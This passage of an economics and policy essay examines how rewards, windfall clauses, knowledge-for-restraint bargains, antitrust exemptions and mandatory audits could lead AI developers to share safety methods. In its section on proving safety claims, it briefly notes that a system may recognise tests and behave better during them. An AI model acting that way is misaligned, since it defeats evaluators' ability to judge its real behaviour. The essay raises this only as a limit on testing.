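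Anthropic then published research on two newer encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the research weakened the mathematics behind them only slightly, and that the company said there was no real-world risk to today's security. A company that hints at a discovery should therefore say at the same time how serious it is.

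### Proving a result without revealing it

If a company says it has a secret algorithm, people have little reason to rebuild their systems unless the company can prove it. Publishing a hash of the algorithm would show that somebody had written it down by that date, but not that it works.

The company could prove its claim by accepting a challenge from sceptics. Breaking an RSA key means finding the two large prime numbers multiplied to make it. Sceptics could create a new key that protects nothing, and the company could return the two numbers. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying them, and nobody would learn how the company had found them.

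Cryptographers have a more general tool called a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or not as he likes, and shows them to you again. You say whether he swapped them, and the two of you repeat this twenty times. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

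Zero-knowledge proofs work for precise statements. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a model gets a certain score on a test without revealing the model, but could not use one to prove that the model is safe, because nobody has written a mathematical definition of safety that covers everything people care about.

For a safety method, the nearest equivalent is a challenge in which outsiders invent new situations and see how the developer's system behaves. If the system handles 300 of them without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in situations of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million, they would need about three million situations without a failure. The result also means little if the system can tell when it is being tested and behaves better during tests.

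Even a limited challenge would help with Arrow's problem of selling information, because a buyer could see evidence that a method works before paying for it. But every rival would also learn that the method exists and is worth looking for.

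## Institutions that reward, permit or require sharing

Disclosure norms don't change a developer's incentives. If a developer earns more by keeping its best safety methods secret, it loses by publishing them. Institutions can reward publication, or they can reduce the reward for being first so that secrets are worth less. Some policies do only one of these, and some do neither.

### Paying for publication

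In the two-developer example, the discoverer earns 60 by keeping its method secret and 15 by publishing it, so a public payment of slightly more than 45 is enough to make it publish. The rival then gets 15 instead of −45. The advantage of discovering the method first therefore falls from 105 to about 45, well below the 80 that the published method is worth to society.

The payment also affects how many developers do the research, which costs 50. When the finder can keep the method secret, both do it. With a payment of 45, a second developer would gain only 22.5 on average by joining in, less than the research costs, so it stays out. But a lone finder nets 15 + 45 − 50 = 10, while its rival gets 15 for doing nothing, so each would rather wait for the other. With a payment between 50 and 100, a developer would rather do the research than leave it to its rival, but has no reason to repeat it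 if its rival is already doing it.

Shavell and van Ypersele's *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* compares public rewards with patents. A patent lets the inventor charge a monopoly price. If demand is a straight line, the inventor earns half of what the invention could be worth, and society loses another quarter because some people who would pay the cost of production won't pay the monopoly price. With a reward, the government pays the inventor and anyone can use the invention.

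Setting the reward is difficult because inventors usually know more than officials about how useful their inventions are. John Stuart Mill preferred patents because a more useful invention earns more without anyone having to judge its usefulness. Shavell and van Ypersele suggest letting inventors choose between a patent and a reward. Those with very valuable inventions can keep their patents, while others take the reward and let everyone use their work. In their model, a suitable optional reward always does better than patents alone.

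The same thing happens when holders can keep a method secret instead of taking a reward. Suppose there are ten safety methods, and secrecy is worth 5 to each of five holders and 95 to each of the other five. Only the first five would accept an offer of 50 per method, and they would receive 250 in total for methods they would have published for slightly more than 25 in total. The purchase may still be worthwhile, because firms are most likely to neglect methods that win few customers.

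Governments have occasionally bought inventions for the public. The British Parliament gave Edward Jenner £30,000 for his smallpox vaccine, and in 1839 France bought the patent for the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. The economist Michael Kremer proposed using an auction to set the price of patent buyouts. The government would usually buy the patent for the public, but it would occasionally have to let the highest bidder take it so that people would bid seriously.

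An auction would be a poor guide to a safety method's social value, because bidders care about the profit they could make, including profit taken from competitors. In the two-developer example, the rival might bid up to 105 for sole use of a method that is worth 80 to society. A method that only protected bystanders would attract almost no bids. Bidders would also have to see a secret method before bidding, whereas a patented method is already public.

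Shavell and van Ypersele prefer rewards that depend on how much of a product people buy. A government could similarly pay according to how many developers use a safety method, and hold back most of the money for a few years while others test the method. But developers may all adopt a cheap method that prevents very little, or adopt one because it lets them build more dangerous systems. In the restraint game, both states would use the method that ended their restraint, so a fund that paid by the number of users would pay the full reward even though the method had made a catastrophe more likely.

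### Giving away part of the prize

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams give up caution to go faster.

Suppose two teams are racing, the leader is ahead by 0.5, and losing is worth nothing. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster is 50%. Now suppose both teams pledge half the prize to good causes, and each values money given by either team at 60% of money it keeps.

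| | No pledge | Half the prize pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's payoff if the AI works | 1 | 0.8 |
| Loser's payoff if the AI works | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chance of disaster | 50% | 20% |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Other team's expected payoff | 0 | 0.24 |

If the leader signs a clause that commits it to give away money, the team behind is less desperate to win, so the leader can be more careful without losing its place. The leader also gains, because the lower risk is worth more to it than the money it gives away. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. But a leader already far enough ahead to be fully cautious would only lose by signing, so it may be easier to agree on a clause before anyone has a large lead.

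A firm would not want to sign alone, so the clause could take effect only once every competitor has joined. Making sure that the winner pays is harder, because a company that controls transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

A windfall clause would not apply to the ordinary profits from a safety feature, but a tax on those profits could work in a similar way. If a tax took half of what the discoverer gains from customers in the two-developer example, the discoverer would earn 35 from secrecy instead of 60. A payment of slightly more than 20 would then be enough to persuade it to publish.

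### Trading knowledge for restraint

States can't rely on a court to enforce their promises to each other, so Stafford and Trager look for a bargain that both sides would want to keep. In their model, two states do research that may eventually lead to transformative AI. Each discovery along the way has ordinary benefits, but research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to finish first. Fewer accidents happen because only one state is doing research.

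A simpler example shows why the size of the gap matters. Suppose winning is worth 100 and sharing costs the leader 15. The laggard values the shared technology at 25. Its own research would be worth 2 after costs, plus the value of any chance it has of winning.

| How far behind the laggard is | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader's gain from the bargain | Laggard's gain from the bargain |
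|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 40% | 25 | −17 |
| 2 steps | 20% | 5 | 3 |
| 3 steps | 5% | −10 | 18 |

The leader and the laggard can agree only when the gap between them is two steps. At one step, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and at three, the leader is so likely to win that it won't give anything up to make certain of it. Stafford and Trager find the same pattern in one of their own examples, where the bargain works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries.

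A large gap doesn't always prevent agreement. If the expected harm to the leader from accidents in the laggard's research is 20, the leader in this example gains 10 from the bargain even when the gap is three steps. And if research has few ordinary benefits, a state that is far behind may stop its research without being offered anything.

Paying the laggard in money would not work as well. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and a laggard that expects this will refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to resume racing remains credible.

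The bargain makes sharing worthwhile for the leader, but it does not reduce the prize for being first. The laggard must agree in advance to give up that prize, and a government that wants to be the world's leading power may refuse. If the bargain later collapses, the two states will also be closer in the race than they might otherwise have been, and close races are often the most dangerous.

Stafford and Trager's historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounced nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances that offered nuclear protection also contributed to this restraint, so it is hard to say how much the technology exchange achieved. Some critics worry that the civilian help spread knowledge useful for making weapons.

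### Sharing nuclear weapon locks

The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. Sharing between enemies was easier to justify in this case because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Sharing was therefore in the United States' interest even if it got nothing in return.

Risk compensation could reduce the benefit, because a government that trusts the locks on its weapons might spread the weapons among more military units or keep more of them ready to fire.

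The amount of detail the recipient needs also matters. Explaining the general idea of a lock reveals little, but a full design might show how the owner's weapons work or how to defeat their locks. The recipient may also fear that a lock designed by an enemy contains a hidden way to disable its weapons. Rival AI developers could face the same difficulty. One developer can tell another to test for a particular kind of deception without revealing much, but helping it apply a complicated training method might require access to both companies' systems.

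### What antitrust law allows

A company that publishes a safety method on its own makes no agreement with its rivals, so antitrust law is rarely an obstacle. Private cooperation between competitors carries more legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers several forms of it, including testing each other's models, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power, and pausing development together when a system crosses a danger threshold. Antitrust authorities might see a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output, and might object if companies exchanged commercially sensitive information.

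American courts assess many agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to it. They condemn others, such as price-fixing, without weighing the two. A joint delay could fall into the second group, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped develop a proposal to change the law. Even under the rule of reason, arguments about public safety tend to do badly, because safety is not a benefit to competition.

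Just Security argues that uncertainty about the law stops companies from cooperating even when cooperation would be legal. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion, but the answer often takes months, and a cautious company lawyer may tell researchers not to contact their counterparts at other companies while they wait.

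Its main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. American companies say that Chinese developers have done this to their models on a large scale. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. Stopping it could keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also give the companies involved a longer period of exclusivity and so increase the reward for being first. The companies would want to stop it even if safety were not at stake.

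It is hard to know how much cooperation antitrust law prevents, because a company that doesn't want to help its rivals can blame the law. Some cooperation has gone ahead without an exemption. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which they tested each other's models. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

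### The proposed exemption

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies from antitrust claims when they share information or help each other to reduce certain AI risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing.

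The covered risks include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft by countries such as China. Many everyday harms, such as biased decisions or fake intimate images, are not covered.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of its conduct, if any, had another purpose. That could be difficult to prove when sharing a method that makes systems both safer and easier to sell. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the covered risks overall. This might include sharing a method that set off a more dangerous race.

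The bill specifies that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. It has no matching clause for joint delays, although the companies would still have to prove their purpose. It also requires the government to keep notices of joint delays secret, so customers and competitors might never learn that companies had agreed to a delay.

The exemption would permit sharing, but the discoverer in the two-developer example would still lose 45 by giving its method away. The permission to delay could matter more. In Gan's model, the laboratories do far better under a common limit on research than when they race, and the bill would let them agree on one. However, each would still gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

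Congress set a precedent in 2015 with a law that protects companies when they tell each other about cyberattacks. Companies had been reluctant to do so, and a reassuring statement from the antitrust agencies in 2014 had not been enough, partly because it could not bind private plaintiffs. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that a stopgap measure keeps the protection in place only until 11 December 2026. Companies may hesitate to build lasting arrangements on an exemption that Congress can let lapse.

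Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) called the chances of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026 slim.

### Talks between companies and the White House accord

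In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help create ways to slow AI development if necessary. Experts quoted by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, say they want the government involved because no company can credibly slow down alone.

By mid-September, OpenAI had been discussing safety measures with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need an antitrust waiver and compared their work to cooperation between airlines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for permission to coordinate with rivals. The two positions may be compatible, because Amodei wanted the companies to agree on a slower pace, and such an agreement is legally riskier than exchanging safety information.

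AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow development, potentially harming people who pay for their products. Guidance from federal agencies could not have prevented a private suit like this, but an exemption passed by Congress might give the companies a defence.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment, and have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

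The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, and this would be true even if its controls were compulsory, because they don't limit speed. The audits could still make each company's systems safer.

The accord also does little to reward publishing, since it doesn't require companies to release the results of their audits. The regular meetings might achieve more than they could in Gan's model if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond when a rival speeds up. Meetings and audits could help companies notice that a rival is speeding up, but only if they learn something about each other's unreleased systems, which antitrust lawyers may advise them not to discuss.

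### Requiring audits and reports

Governments can require companies to disclose what they know, rather than rewarding or permitting disclosure. This suits knowledge about accidents better than knowledge of new research methods. The discoverer in the two-developer example would not do the research if the law forced it to publish its method. Officials also can't demand a method that they don't know exists. A duty to report an accident does not remove the incentive to produce the knowledge, because the accident has already happened.

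Test results are harder to deal with because a company that must report any dangerous ability it finds may decide not to look for one. A reporting rule therefore works better if it also requires testing or lets someone else do the tests.

Felstead notes that the European Union's AI Act sets evaluation, risk-reduction and reporting requirements for providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks.

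According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a proposal in the American Congress would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety reports before releasing those models and to report accidents to a federal centre. Auditors licensed by the centre would look for safety incidents, and developers would have to report any potential hazard the auditors found. Each violation would carry a penalty of $1 million.

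That penalty may be too small to change a large company's behaviour. Suppose a company would lose $20 million in sales by reporting an accident and has a 30% chance of being caught if it doesn't report it. Its expected penalty is 30% of $1 million, or $300,000, which is far less than the lost sales. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would save $19 million by staying silent, unless the government counted each day of silence as a separate violation.

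An auditor's value to the public also depends on whom it may tell. If it reports only to the company, customers and regulators learn nothing that the company wants to hide. If it can publish whatever it likes, it may reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it, or give rivals the company's commercial secrets. One compromise is to let the company remove specific technical details, perhaps for a fixed time, but not change or suppress the auditor's conclusions. The auditor could also say publicly how much the company removed. An auditor that needs the company's permission to return may still soften its findings, so a right to publish is more useful when the auditor also has a right of access.

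### Whether cooperation protects incumbents

Companies that cooperate on safety could use that cooperation to protect themselves from competition. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

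The suspicion has some basis in theory. In the earlier example with five developers, each developer without the safety method loses customers worth 50. Two developers that share the method only with each other gain 90 each, but if all five have it, each gains 30. Members of a small safety club can therefore have a strong reason to keep others out.

Regulation can have a similar effect. A $5 million audit costs 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half for one that earns $10 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most powerful systems, as the proposal in Congress does.

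Supporters of the Senate bill reply that companies would bear the burden of proof, and that the government could take them to court. Just Security adds that the bill would also protect small developers, most of which have no access to the Frontier Model Forum. But small developers would benefit only if larger ones chose to share with them, because the bill protects exchanges between any two companies without requiring them to include a third.

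Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed creating an antitrust exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber represents businesses and chose the experts itself, so their answers are not a representative survey of the profession.

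The objection is weakest when companies publish what they know, because a method that anyone may use cannot keep newcomers out. A public fund could make publication a condition of payment. Some information is too dangerous to publish, but companies could still offer it on equal terms to any developer that can keep it secure.

Joint delays are harder to defend against the charge. They let established companies avoid the cost of racing each other and make customers wait longer for better products. Gan replies that a limit on research differs from an agreement on prices or output. It would also free computing power to serve customers with existing AI models. Gan does not claim that this makes an exemption harmless, since Gan's model leaves out prices and benefits to customers. Outsiders could judge a delay more easily if the companies had to publish their reasons for it once it ended, but the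 Senate bill would keep the notices secret indefinitely.
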